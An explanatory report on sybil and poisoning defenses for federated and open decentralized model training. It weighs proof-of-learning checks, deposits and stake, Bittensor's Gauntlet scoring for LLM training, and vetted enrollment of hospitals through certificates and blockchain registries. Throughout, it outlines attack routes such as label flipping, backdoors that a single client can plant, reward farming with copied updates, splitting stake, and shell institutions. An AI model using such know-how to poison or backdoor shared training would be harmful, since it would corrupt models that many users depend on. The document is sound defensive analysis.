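In the basic scheme, the trainer saves the model at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier picks some intervals, repeats the training and checks whether it arrives at the next saved model. This check takes far more work than checking a delay function. The verifier also needs the training data, which in federated learning stays with the client.

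Repeating the training also doesn't give exactly the same result. Gensyn's *Verde* announcement notes that the same program often gives different answers on different hardware even without cheating, including on two models of graphics processor from the same manufacturer. The verifier therefore has to accept small deviations, and a cheat can try to stay within them. For example, a cheat can make up a plausible series of saved models, then search for slightly altered training examples that make each model seem to follow from the one before. Inputs with such small, deliberate changes are called adversarial examples. *SEDULity* (2025), a proof-of-learning framework for blockchains, cites an attack paper with that phrase in its title and a survey on whether "proof-of-useful-work" is "really useful".

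Gensyn, a company that wants to train models on other people's computers, has built software that fixes the order in which a processor carries out arithmetic operations, so that honest machines produce identical outputs down to the last bit. *Verde* (2025), the accompanying paper, uses this to settle disputes between trainers. If two trainers report different results for the same job, the protocol finds the first step at which they diverge, and a referee repeats only that step. This should catch a trainer who skips work or tampers with the procedure. But it requires a second trainer with the same data, and in a federation only the client has its data.

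Training has two other weaknesses as a puzzle. Servers with graphics processors train much faster than phones, so the attacker's speed advantage would be closer to that with hash puzzles than with delay functions. Training also isn't tied to a particular identity, so an attacker could train once and submit slightly different copies of the result for many sybils, unless the protocol derived something like the order of the training examples from each client's key and the current round. The verifier would then have to check that order too.

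Most existing proposals are for blockchains. In these, training replaces the hash puzzles that decide who adds the next block, and the training task can be public. For decentralized learning, Mosqueda González and colleagues list efficient verification of training as an open problem. Efficient verification would exclude fake clients that don't train, such as those in Cao and Gong's attack. It would not exclude the sybils that defeated every defense in the spam experiment, because a client that trains on flipped labels does as much work as an honest one.

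## Can a financial stake deter fake clients?

Because a deposit is refundable, an operator can set it much higher than any fee a volunteer would pay. But a deposit deters an attacker only if someone can distinguish harmful clients from honest ones, and the aggregation rules described earlier often fail to do this.

A system can require a fixed deposit for each identity and then count all identities equally, or it can give each identity influence in proportion to its stake. Proof-of-stake blockchains take the second approach. A node's chance of adding the next block depends on how many tokens it holds (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*).

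### Splitting a stake

Suppose nine honest participants have staked 100 units each, and an attacker also has 100 units. The attacker can stake all 100 under one identity or split them across ten.

| Rule | One identity with 100 units | Ten identities with 10 units each |
|---|---|---|
| Influence proportional to stake | 10% | 10% |
| One vote per identity | 10% | 53% |
| Minimum reward of 2 units per identity | 2 units | 20 units |
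| Penalty limited to the stake of the identity caught | 100 units | 10 units |

Under the first rule, an attacker gains nothing by splitting a stake, because influence is proportional to stake. Ten identities that each hold a tenth of the stake have the same total influence as one identity holding all of it. Every other rule in the table gives each identity some votes, rewards or protection regardless of its stake, so an attacker gets more of these by adding identities.

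A federation could apply the linear rule by weighting each update by the client's stake instead of its declared number of examples. To hold a share $b$ of the weight against honest stakes totaling $S$, an attacker would need to stake $Sb/(1-b)$. This is the earlier formula for the number of sybils, with money in place of clients. If honest clients have staked a million dollars, an attacker would need about 429,000 dollars for a 30 percent share, however many identities they use. But a rich hospital with few patients would then shape the model more than a poor one with many. Most federated designs avoid this by using stake to decide who joins or who checks the updates, and counting all updates equally, which returns them to the second row of the table.

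### Stakes that an attacker can shield

The last row matters even in systems where splitting brings no extra votes. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, studies restaking, in which the owner of staked tokens pledges the same tokens as security for several services. In the paper's example, an attacker has staked 200 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and the attack requires only 100. The attacker loses all 200 as a penalty if they are staked under a single identity, but can lose at most 100 by splitting them equally between two identities and using only one for the attack.

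One remedy is to base the penalty on how much stake the attack needed. Chitra and colleagues examine a rule that charges each attacking identity its stake minus the surplus, which is the amount by which the attackers' combined stake exceeded the requirement. An attacker then saves nothing by holding stake back. But the rule subtracts the surplus once for every identity, so an attacker can lose less by splitting its stake. In one of their examples, an attacker with 1.5 units under a single identity and a surplus of 0.17 loses 1.33. If the attacker splits the 1.5 units among three identities that all take part, the total loss falls to about 1.0.

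A second rule takes the same percentage from every attacking identity, so splitting the attacking stake doesn't change the total penalty. Holding some stake back can become profitable again, though, when an attack hits several services that need different amounts of stake. Chitra and colleagues prove that no penalty rule can remove the incentives both to split stake and to hold it back in every case if it meets three conditions: identical identities pay the same total however many there are, the penalty leaves the attackers with no more stake than the attack requires, and nobody loses more than they staked. Admitting only approved identities doesn't remove the problem, because the attacker may have several approved ones.

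The theorem applies most directly to a federation whose clients use one deposit for several training jobs. If each identity has a separate, equal deposit, an attacker who holds back half the sybils also gives up half the influence, so shielding helps only an attacker with more stake than the attack needs. An operator could try to confiscate the deposits of all the attacker's identities at once, but it would have to know which identities the attacker controls.

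### When a deposit deters

Let $G$ be the attacker's expected gain, $s$ the number of sybils, $d$ the deposit for each, and $p$ the probability that the operator detects a given sybil and keeps its deposit. The attack doesn't pay if

$$G < p\,s\,d.$$

In the earlier federation of 10,000 honest clients, an attacker needs 4,286 sybils to reach a 30 percent share. The next table gives the smallest deposit that deters this attack, assuming it is worth 50,000 dollars.

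| Probability of detection | Deposit per identity | Total deposits of honest clients |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 dollars | 130,000 dollars |
| 50% | 23 dollars | 233,000 dollars |
| 10% | 117 dollars | 1.2 million dollars |
| 1% | 1,167 dollars | 11.7 million dollars |

An attacker who escapes detection loses only the use of the money. At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, locking up 117 dollars for a month costs an honest client 49 cents. An attacker who makes 4,286 such deposits ties up half a million dollars and loses about 2,100 dollars in interest. That is more than the 1,100 dollars for American text-message verifications and far more than the 27 dollars for ten-second puzzles, but small compared with a gain of 50,000 dollars. Having to raise half a million dollars may well deter more attackers than the lost interest does.

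The condition is much harder to meet if an attack needs few identities. If a single client can plant a backdoor, as *DOPA* reports, then $s = 1$, and the deposit must be 500,000 dollars for the same gain and a 10 percent chance of detection.

A backdoor may go unnoticed until months after training ends, when the operator has usually returned the deposits. Holding them longer raises the cost for everyone, including honest clients. Secure aggregation also hides individual updates, so the operator may notice that someone has damaged the model without knowing whose deposit to keep.

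### Honest clients who lose their deposits

Honest clients with unusual data often look like attackers. Suppose the operator wrongly confiscates an honest client's deposit with probability $q$, and taking part is worth $v$ to that client. Ignoring interest, the client should join only if $qd < v$. The deposit therefore has to satisfy

$$\frac{G}{ps} < d < \frac{v}{q}.$$

Such a deposit exists only if

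$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{G}{sv}.$$

An operator cannot make up for a detector that is too inaccurate by asking for a larger deposit, because a larger deposit raises the expected losses of attackers and honest clients in the same proportion. In the example, the attack is worth about $11.70 per sybil. If taking part is worth $1 to an honest client, the detector must be at least 12 times as likely to catch a sybil as to punish an honest client. If taking part is worth only 10 cents, the detector must be at least 117 times as likely.

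Existing rules fall far short of that in difficult cases. In the SyDeLP spam experiment, Multi-Krum had to reject at least 7 of the 67 honest clients in every round. If a single rejection cost a client its deposit, and rejections fell on honest clients at random, each would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of keeping its deposit through 100 rounds. If the operator instead took 1 percent of the deposit per rejection, a typical honest client would lose about a tenth of its deposit over those 100 rounds. But a client whose data is so unusual that the rule rejects it every time would lose the whole deposit, as would a sybil rejected every time.

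People tend to dislike losing money they deposited in good faith, so the clients who leave may include many who would have come out ahead on average by staying. Clients with the rarest data have the most reason to leave. When they do, the remaining honest clients are more alike, and the next unusual client is easier to mistake for an attacker.

An appeal process would help, but in federated learning the evidence is the client's private data. An honest hospital could clear itself by showing its patient records to a judge, but hospitals join federations to avoid sharing those records.

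### Stake in federated designs

Biscotti, DeepChain and BlockFLow each attach something of value to a client's identity, but they differ greatly in what a client can lose and what triggers the loss.

Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Biscotti*, replace the central server with a blockchain. Stake in Biscotti is a reputation that clients earn by contributing, though Shayan and colleagues expect it to bring a payment when training ends. Each round has four steps:

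1. Clients compute updates and hide them with random noise that other clients committed to in advance.
2. A verification committee runs Multi-Krum on the noisy updates, and an update needs signatures from a majority of the committee.
3. An aggregation committee adds up the accepted updates without seeing any one of them.
4. Clients whose updates went into the total, and the members of both committees, gain stake.

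A lottery weighted by stake fills the committees, so splitting an existing stake doesn't improve an attacker's chances of controlling them. In a test on handwritten digits, 30 of 100 clients labeled 1s as 7s. All clients started with 10 units of stake and gained 5 at a time. With only three verifiers, the attackers could expect a majority in about 22 percent of the early rounds, and they got some poisoned updates accepted. The model recovered because honest clients earned stake faster, raising their share of the total from 70 to 87 percent.

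Shayan and colleagues then used 26 verifiers among 200 clients, and the model converged as fast as one trained without an attack. They chose 26 to keep the chance of a malicious majority below 1 percent per round. If the attackers' share of stake stays at 30 percent, a 1 percent chance per round gives about a 60 percent chance of at least one malicious majority over 100 rounds. The true figure is lower because no client can hold two verifier seats. Biscotti also took 267 minutes to train a model that ordinary federated learning trained in 21.

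The lottery only partly protects against sybils. Stake determines who judges the updates, but Multi-Krum counts every client's update equally, so an attacker with many identities and little stake could outnumber the honest updates. Shayan and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the attacker controls at most 30 percent of the clients and less than 30 percent of the stake. Since every accepted update earns the same amount, ten sybils that behave well earn ten times as much stake as one. Shayan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build up stake honestly and then turn malicious. Their experiments divided the data uniformly, which avoided Multi-Krum's difficulty with unusual honest clients.

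*DeepChain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built on the blockchain platform Corda that uses real deposits. Two surveys, *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) and *Enhancing Trust and Privacy in Distributed Networks* (2024), explain that clients who miss deadlines or carry out a step incorrectly lose their deposits to the honest clients. These offenses are easy to prove, which keeps wrongful penalties rare, at least for clients with a reliable connection, but they don't include poisoning. A related patent application, *Auditable Privacy Protection Deep Learning Platform Construction Method* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020), uses "reliable" parameters to mean correctly encrypted ones. A client that trains on flipped labels and encrypts the result properly would presumably keep its deposit. The 2018 paper evaluated encryption performance and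 training accuracy, but not how many attackers a deposit deters.

Giving forfeited deposits to the other clients also weakens the penalty. If each remaining identity gets an equal share and a third of them are the attacker's sybils, the attacker recovers a third of what it lost.

*BlockFLA* (2020) describes a way to penalize poisoning itself. Any client may accuse another of sending a backdoor. If a check confirms the accusation, the accused client's deposit goes to the remaining clients; otherwise the accuser loses its own. This discourages frivolous accusations, but probably most justified ones too. With $N$ clients and equal shares, a successful accuser gains only $1/(N-1)$ of a deposit, while an unsuccessful one loses a whole deposit. An accusation is therefore profitable on average only if the accuser is more than $(N-1)/N$ certain, which is 90 percent with 10 clients and 99 percent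 with 100. Clients who care about the model itself might be willing to accuse when less certain.

BlockFLow, by Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal (2020), in *BlockFLow*, makes refunds depend on quality. Every client posts a bond, trains a model with added privacy noise, and tests everyone else's model on its own data. A client's score is the lower of two numbers. The first is the median rating that its model received. The second measures how closely its own ratings matched the medians, based on its worst mismatch. If that mismatch is $t$, the second number is

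$$\frac{0.5-t}{0.5+t}$$

or zero if $t$ is above 0.5, before the contract rescales it so that the best client has 1. The contract refunds the bonds in proportion to the scores.

A hospital with unusual patients can score low on both numbers. Its model does worse on other hospitals' patients, and other hospitals' models do worse on its patients, so its honest ratings differ from the median. A difference of just 0.1 on one model reduces the second number to 0.67.

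Mugunthan and colleagues ran most of their tests with 50 clients, on census records and a second classification dataset. Clients with more data scored higher. When a minority of clients trained on random data or inverted labels, or gave one another perfect ratings, they scored lower than honest clients. This is better evidence of detection than there is for the other designs, although the models were simple and the attacks crude. Mugunthan and colleagues state that the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the reward, but their experiments measured scores, not money gained or lost.

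BlockFLow relies on advance approval of accounts, not on its bond, to keep sybils out. Mugunthan and colleagues require approval because one person could otherwise enroll many times on a public blockchain and get a disproportionate vote, but they leave the approval to others. They also accept that several clients may submit the same model. With open enrollment, an attacker could exploit this by submitting one good model from many accounts. Suppose 40 honest clients score 0.8, and an attacker's ten accounts submit the same model, which scores 1. If the contract paid out all 50 bonds in proportion to score, each of the attacker's accounts would get back 1.19 bonds and each honest client 0.95. The attacker would profit from every additional account without harming the model.

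Mugunthan and colleagues acknowledge that clients with poor data or little computing power may lose money under the scheme even if their contribution is useful, and that those who cannot afford the bond cannot join. They suggest giving the same refund to every client above a quality threshold. This would help small clients, but it would also give an attacker a reason to split one large dataset into many that each barely meet the threshold.

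### Open networks that train language models

Several networks now train large language models on computers that belong to different people around the world. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their training run is the largest they know of that was open to anyone. It produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, and participants could join or leave during training. The runs for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, and Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network, accepted only approved participants.

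Participants in all of these runs contribute computing power and train on public text rather than private data, so whoever checks their work can have the same text. Gensyn's dispute protocol, Verde, also depends on checkers having access to the training data. Like federated learning, the open runs face the problem of strangers sending updates to a common model.

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI services in its own currency, TAO. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the network as a collection of marketplaces called subnets, whose creators decide what "miners" must do and how "validators" score them. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports 128 active subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Of the new currency a subnet receives, 41 percent goes to miners, 41 percent to validators and 18 percent to the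 subnet's owner.

The reward for mining attracts sybils that want payment. They have no wish to damage the model. They want to collect several rewards for one piece of work. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) name two such tricks: copying someone else's update before the deadline, and registering several times to upload the same update. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, first ran on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, for 20,000 rounds. Validators have to post stake. Miners need no approval, and Gauntlet judges them by their work:

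1. It assigns each miner its own portion of the text for the round.
2. A validator picks a few miners at random and measures how much each one's update reduces the model's error on random text. A ranking system turns these results into a rating.
3. The validator checks whether the update helps more on the miner's assigned text than on random text. An honest miner's usually does. A copied update does so only about half the time, so the copier's average on this test stays near zero.
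4. Gauntlet multiplies the rating by that average to get the miner's score, and pays miners in proportion to the square of their scores (after subtracting the lowest score).
5. The 15 best miners' updates go into the model with equal weight.

Squaring the scores is meant to make one strong identity more profitable than many weak ones. If a miner with ten graphics processors scores 10, and ten miners with one processor each score 1, the single identity earns 100 shares and the ten identities earn 10 between them. But this assumes that scores rise in proportion to computing power. If scores are instead proportional to computing power raised to the exponent $a$, splitting it equally among $k$ identities multiplies the total reward by $k^{1-2a}$, so splitting increases the reward whenever $a$ is below one half. For example, if ten times the computing power only doubles the score, the single identity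 earns 4 shares and the ten identities earn 10. Larger batches of training data usually bring diminishing returns, so this case may not be rare.

The assigned text is the stronger defense. It ties each miner's work to one identity and one round, as a good puzzle must, and the work is useful. An attacker might still save computation by training one good update and slightly adjusting a copy for each sybil's assigned text. These copies could perhaps pass, because the check tests only whether an update helps more on that text.

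Hardware requirements raise the price of joining further. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant in Covenant-72B to have at least eight B200s, Nvidia processors built for data centers. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for a Llama 2 model of similar size, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Open admission evidently didn't ruin the model, though the score is little evidence of what a determined attacker could have done.

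Gauntlet is weaker against poisoning than against reward farming. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that it may not detect some malicious behavior, and that a single bad update can be included before the miner's score falls. They scale all updates to the same size to limit the damage. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators could compare five miners per round. If a subnet had 250 miners, each would be tested about once every 50 rounds. Even when a miner is tested, a backdoor that leaves ordinary text unaffected would probably pass.

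A federation of phones or hospitals could not use Gauntlet's method, because the server cannot assign data to its clients or measure whether an update fits data the server has never seen.

### Wealth, and gains from outside

Making influence proportional to stake removes the advantage of having many identities, but it gives more influence to those with more money. In the first version of Gauntlet, the validator with the highest stake supplied the list of the 15 miners whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could decentralize.

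One large holder, the company Yuma, has more than 200 million dollars staked on Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*, which draws on Yuma's own announcement. This stake is about 6 percent of what all TAO was worth in March 2026.

If influence grows more slowly than stake, for instance with its square root, a rich participant has less influence but can regain it by splitting its stake among several identities. Suppose ten participants stake 10 units each and a rich one stakes 100. With one identity, the rich participant has half the influence under the linear rule and 24 percent under the square-root rule. Under the square-root rule, splitting its stake equally among ten identities raises its share to 50 percent, and using a hundred raises it to 76 percent. A rule that favors small stakes therefore needs a separate check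 on identities. Gauntlet's squared rewards, by contrast, discourage splitting but favor whoever already has the most hardware.

Attackers who gain from outside the system are harder to deter, because neither rewards nor squared scores matter to them. A company that wants a keyboard to suggest its brand will forgo any payment for good updates, and the operator can only guess what the suggestion is worth to the company. If it is worth ten million dollars and the chance of detection is 10 percent, the deposit in the federation of 10,000 clients rises to about 23,000 dollars each, which would exclude nearly everyone. With a billion honest clients, the attacker needs 429 million sybils, so a deposit of 23 cents each would be enough. Even so, many people would probably turn off a free keyboard feature rather than pay a deposit for it.

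If the stake is in the network's own currency, a successful attack may reduce the currency's value, which gives large holders a reason to protect the network. But an attacker can bet on the price falling and profit from the damage, treating the lost stake as a cost of the attack.

Finally, the money at risk may not be the attacker's. Someone who takes over an honest client's device can send poisoned updates in the client's name, and if the operator detects them, that client loses the deposit.

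## What does vetted enrollment secure, and whom does it exclude?

Puzzles and deposits require computation or money for each identity, whereas vetted enrollment limits the number of identities by tying each one to something hard to duplicate, such as a hospital license. But vetting doesn't stop an approved hospital from sending harmful updates, and the process is so slow that some hospitals never get in.

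### From application to first update

Most of the work of enrolling a hospital comes before it installs any software. *Real-world federated learning in radiology* lists the need for on-site staff and for contracts between each site and the initiative, possibly under several legal systems. Ethics committees review the project, and lawyers negotiate data use agreements, which set out what each party may do with the data and who owns the trained model. According to *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), these steps often take 6 to 12 months.

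Regulators approve a named institution for a single study, and only until a set date, according to *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026).

The hospital then needs a credential that the server can check. The usual kind is a certificate, a file in which an authority signs the statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. The hospital proves that it is the holder by signing messages with the matching private key. NVIDIA's *Distributed Provisioning* describes how this works in FLARE, the company's open-source framework for running federations:

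1. The hospital's administrator generates a key pair and writes a short file with the site's name and organization.
2. The administrator sends the file and a certificate request to the project admin, who runs the federation's certificate authority. The private key stays at the hospital.
3. The project admin approves the request and returns a signed package with the certificate, the authority's own root certificate and the server's address.
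4. The project admin sends a fingerprint (a hash) of the root certificate through a separate channel. The hospital compares it with the package, so that it doesn't join an impostor's federation.
5. The hospital builds its startup kit from the package and connects to the server.

OpenFL, another framework, uses a phone call for the opposite check. Under the procedure in OpenFL's *Public Key Infrastructure (PKI)*, the person who signs certificates calls the applicant, who reads out a hash of the request. This shows that the request the signer received is the one the applicant generated, and the documentation calls this step the "root of trust". Neither procedure establishes that the hospital exists or has a license, so the signer has to know that already from the legal work.

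A certificate normally lasts longer than some of the approvals behind it, so the server should keep checking. Zhang and colleagues built a platform called FLA³ for this purpose and installed it at five institutions of BloodCounts!, a blood-test research consortium, in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. The server lets hospital $n$ train in study $\sigma$ at time $\tau$ only if

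$$\tau < e_\sigma \;\wedge\; n \in M_\sigma \;\wedge\; \tau < e_{n,\sigma} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{role}(n) = \text{participant}.$$

Here $e_\sigma$ is the date the study's approval expires, $M_\sigma$ is the set of the study's members, and $e_{n,\sigma}$ is the date the hospital's own membership ends. A hospital with the observer role may evaluate the model but not train it. The server applies the test when a hospital connects, when it joins a study, and in every round before combining the updates. If any information is missing, the server refuses. Without the check in every round, a hospital whose ethics approval lapsed midway could keep training unnoticed, which might invalidate the whole study.

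Zhang and colleagues tested these rules with 47 requests, 19 of which were attempts to bypass them with missing, malformed or duplicated information. All 47 produced the correct decision. The platform is meant to guard against approved participants who exceed their approval, and it leaves the handling of poisoned updates to the aggregation rule.

### What current frameworks check

Many published designs omit authentication. In a review of 89 methods for federated learning in healthcare, Zhang and colleagues found that 87 did not authenticate the participating computers. The main frameworks all support authentication, but an operator has to choose the right settings.

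Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* describes two modes for Flower, the framework that FLA³ extends. By default, each client signs its requests with its own key, which stops others from impersonating it, but any client may connect with any key. This does not stop sybils, since an attacker can generate a new key for each one. In the stricter mode, the operator registers the public key of every permitted client, and the server rejects all others. According to OpenFL's *fx aggregator command*, OpenFL's server takes a list of authorized collaborators when it starts. OpenFL also lets an operator who trusts the network switch off encrypted, authenticated connections.

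These tools enforce distinct names or keys, which is weaker than enforcing distinct institutions. According to NVIDIA's documentation, FLARE's central provisioning tool doesn't allow two participants to have the same name. Its code doesn't compare their organizations, so one hospital could appear as "site-1" and "site-2". The tool also generates everyone's private keys, so whoever runs it could impersonate any site. The procedure described above avoids this by leaving each key with its owner. NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* lists that procedure among the version's additions.

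Removing a client works differently in each framework. Flower permanently bars the removed key, but the same institution can return if the operator registers a new one. FLARE has a command that stops a client from reconnecting, even after the server restarts, but NVIDIA's *System Command* notes that it does not revoke the client's certificate. The block is stored in a file on one server, so a second server that trusts the same certificate authority would presumably still accept the client. OpenFL's semi-automatic procedure gives a hospital 24 hours to exchange a token for a certificate that is valid for a year. Someone who steals the private key unnoticed can use it until the certificate expires.

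Real federations sometimes use simpler methods. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, eight German university hospitals trained a model on heart scans. The server sat behind a firewall at Heidelberg University and required an encrypted connection, a username and password, and an approved IP address. This is probably enough to keep strangers out when the eight hospitals already know one another.

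### Admission through a ledger

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* proposes moving the list of approved hospitals from the operator's server to a blockchain.

The issuer could be a licensing board, a health ministry or a body that the hospitals set up themselves. It checks the hospital's license and accreditation, then signs a verifiable credential, a standard format for signed claims about a holder. The credential contains the address of the hospital's blockchain account, the time of issue and an expiry date. Anyone can submit it to the registry, a smart contract (a program that every node of the blockchain runs). The registry accepts the credential if the issuer signed it, it has not expired, and it was issued later than any previous credential or revocation for the same address. Submitted credentials are public, so without the last condition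 a revoked hospital could get back in by submitting its old one again.

In each round, an approved hospital trains the model, records a hash of its update in the registry, and sends the update directly to the server. The registry rejects hashes from unapproved addresses, and the server combines only updates that match an accepted hash. If the issuer revokes a credential during a round, an update whose hash the registry has already accepted still counts in that round.

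Tertulino and colleagues state four assumptions:

- The issuer is honest, and nobody else has its signing key.
- The signatures and hash functions are secure.
- The ledger keeps its records intact and eventually includes every valid transaction.
- The server follows the protocol and combines exactly the accepted updates.

They prove that, under these assumptions, no update from an identity without a valid credential contributes to the model. The proof rules out each of the attacker's options. Forging a credential would require the issuer's key, and using a hospital's credential would require that hospital's key. Replacing an update after recording its hash would require a second update with the same hash, which is infeasible to find. The server rejects any update with no recorded hash. The proof covers access control and does not show that the accepted updates are any good.

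The test results matched the proof. During training, sybils tried 385 times to authorize themselves and 15,785 times to record an update, and the registry accepted none of these attempts. In separate tests, it also rejected credentials that were forged, expired, revoked or issued to someone else. With ten label-flipping sybils against ten honest hospitals, the AUC was 0.873 with the gate and plain averaging, almost the same as without an attack, but 0.186 with median aggregation and no gate. Given the proof, these results mainly show that the code works as intended. The training runs also used a simpler registry, in which the issuer itself adds addresses to the list.

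The gate failed to record three honest updates out of 31,500 submissions by approved hospitals, probably because of temporary errors on the test machine.

### Hospitals that pass the check and then attack

Tertulino and colleagues also tested insider attacks, in which the largest one or two of the ten hospitals flipped the labels of their own records from round 10. This experiment included no sybils.

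| Poisoning hospitals | AUC, gate with plain averaging | AUC, gate with median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| 1 | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.893 |

With plain averaging, an attack by two licensed hospitals was enough to make the mean result worse than guessing. Each condition was run only three times, and the results varied widely. The three runs with two insiders ended at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204, so the model still performed fairly well in one of them. The insiders had extra influence because plain averaging weights each hospital by its number of records, and they had the most.

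The median was unaffected because two of ten hospitals are a small minority. It could tolerate at most four malicious hospitals, and fewer if the attack is subtler or the honest hospitals differ a lot. Tertulino and colleagues did not test backdoors or insiders that exaggerate their number of records. They recommend combining the gate with a robust aggregation rule, which seems right because the gate stops an attacker from creating a majority and the rule limits what a minority can do.

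The experiment is also relevant to compromised clients. An attacker who breaks into an approved hospital's computer gets the hospital's key and data, and the server cannot distinguish the attacker from the hospital.

### The price of a fake hospital

Under the gate, an attacker must deceive or corrupt the issuer to add a sybil, whereas before it was enough to generate a key. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that a careless or corrupt issuer would let sybils in again, but nobody seems to have measured what deceiving or corrupting one would cost.

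An attacker could deceive the issuer by setting up a shell institution with a registered company, an office address, and a forged or purchased license. The risk of exposure may matter more than the money. Suppose each shell has a 20 percent chance of exposure, and a single exposure leads the issuer to review all its recent approvals. Against ten honest hospitals, an attacker needs ten shells to make up half of the federation, and all ten escape exposure with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 percent. Making up a third of the federation takes five shells and succeeds about 33 percent of the time. A single shell succeeds 80 percent of the time. Vetting works best against attacks that need many identities, and much less well against a backdoor that one client can plant.

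The attacker may not need a shell if the issuer keeps poor records. The registry checks addresses, so it would not detect that one hospital held valid credentials for two of them. This could happen by accident when a hospital loses its key and needs a credential for a new address. If the issuer forgets to revoke the old credential, whoever finds the lost key has a second identity.

A company that owns several licensed hospitals can enroll all of them, because each passes the check honestly. If the ownership is public, the hospitals are not strictly sybils, but the aggregation rule is just as exposed to them. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025) says that a cross-silo federation typically selects only 5 to 10 clients per round. A company that owns five of ten hospitals controls half the clients, and so does a contractor that runs the computers of five separate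 hospitals, or anyone who hacks that contractor.

An operator could reduce this risk by averaging the updates from each owner's hospitals, then taking the median across owners. The company with five hospitals would count as one of six participants instead of five of ten. But the issuer would have to trace ownership, which can be harder than checking a license. The patients in those five hospitals would also have less influence on the model.

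An attacker pays about as much for each new shell as for the last, but one who corrupts the issuer, by bribing an employee or stealing the signing key, can issue any number of credentials at no further cost. A public registry would help expose this, since twenty approved addresses in a consortium of ten hospitals would look wrong. But the credential contains only an address and two dates, so an auditor would need the issuer's own records to find out which ten are fake. Requiring signatures from two independent issuers would make corruption harder, but every honest applicant would need a second review.

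Letting members vote on newcomers avoids reliance on a single issuer, but it is subject to Douceur's result about vouching. Once attackers hold enough votes, they can admit as many accomplices as they like. Members may also vote to keep out competitors. Zhao and colleagues give credit scoring as a possible use of federated learning among banks, and established banks that control admission to such a federation would have an incentive to reject a new rival.

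### Is the ledger worth its cost?

Tertulino and colleagues calculated what it costs ten hospitals to record their updates, assuming one ether costs 3,000 dollars. The fee also depends on the price of gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation and storage. A rollup processes transactions outside the main network and posts compressed data to it, which makes gas much cheaper.

| | Ethereum mainnet, 20 gwei per unit of gas | Arbitrum rollup, 0.1 gwei per unit of gas |
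|---|---|---|
| One round | 28 dollars | 0.14 dollars |
| 100 rounds | 2,812 dollars | 14 dollars |

The rollup figures exclude the fee for posting data to the main network. Gas prices vary widely, and at 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether), a mainnet round would cost 1.41 dollars. New pricing rules, already in use on one of Ethereum's test networks, would raise the 28-dollar figure to about 37 dollars. Only hashes go on the ledger, so a larger model costs no more.

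Delay is a bigger problem than fees on the main network. A transaction took a median of 10.6 seconds to confirm on the Ethereum test network, about twice as long as a hospital trains in each round, and 1.2 seconds on the rollup's test network. Tertulino and colleagues suggest confirming each round's updates while hospitals train for the next. Neither the fees nor the delays seem likely to deter a hospital that has spent half a year or more on contracts.

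An attacker pays no fee for rejected attempts, because the sender's software detects that the registry would refuse a transaction before the transaction is broadcast. The attacker can therefore keep trying and might overload the servers through which hospitals reach the ledger. Tertulino and colleagues leave this threat out of their analysis.

They also concede that an ordinary server could exclude sybils just as well by accepting only clients with a certificate from the same issuer, at negligible cost and with a delay of milliseconds. The ledger's advantage is that several servers can share one list of approved hospitals, so a revocation reaches all of them at once. It also lets every hospital see which addresses the registry approved and which updates it accepted, while with certificates they have to rely on the operator's own logs.

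This transparency is most useful to hospitals that don't trust the operator, but those hospitals also have reason to doubt the fourth assumption. A dishonest operator could consult the registry, ignore the result, and add whatever it likes to the model. The hospitals would see only the finished model and the hashes, from which they cannot recalculate the average. Tertulino and colleagues say that checking the average would require trusted hardware or verifiable aggregation, which proves that the server did the calculation correctly. Without one of these, the ledger protects a federation against an operator who quietly changes the membership list, but not against one who tampers with the model.

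A federation with one trusted operator is therefore better off with certificates, as Tertulino and colleagues themselves say. A ledger makes more sense when several operators serve the same hospitals and none wants another to control the list. Public logs of issued certificates would provide some of the same transparency without a blockchain, but they would not show which updates the server accepted.

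### Who doesn't get in

*Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes setting up a federation of nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia to train language models on clinical notes. The project ran from 2022 to 2025 and used FLARE. Configuring firewalls took weeks, and agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months. Peltonen and Chomutare say that most of the budget in such a project needs to go to coordination, governance and helping different professions understand one another. They warn that without deliberate countermeasures, federated networks will concentrate power in institutions that are already powerful.

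Sybil protection accounts for only a small part of this burden. Hospitals would need ethics approval and contracts even if nobody created fake identities, and once they have them, checking a license and signing a certificate adds little. Vetting is therefore a cheap defense for medical federations. A federation with no other reason to examine its members would bear the whole cost of vetting for Sybil protection alone, and vetting millions of phone users would be prohibitively expensive.

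Small hospitals are the most likely to drop out. They may have no lawyer who knows data protection law well and nobody to maintain the software. Some give up before they apply. *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026), which presents a free online federated learning guide for health researchers, reports that projects stall because participants don't know where to begin. Guides and standard contracts could help these hospitals without weakening the vetting.

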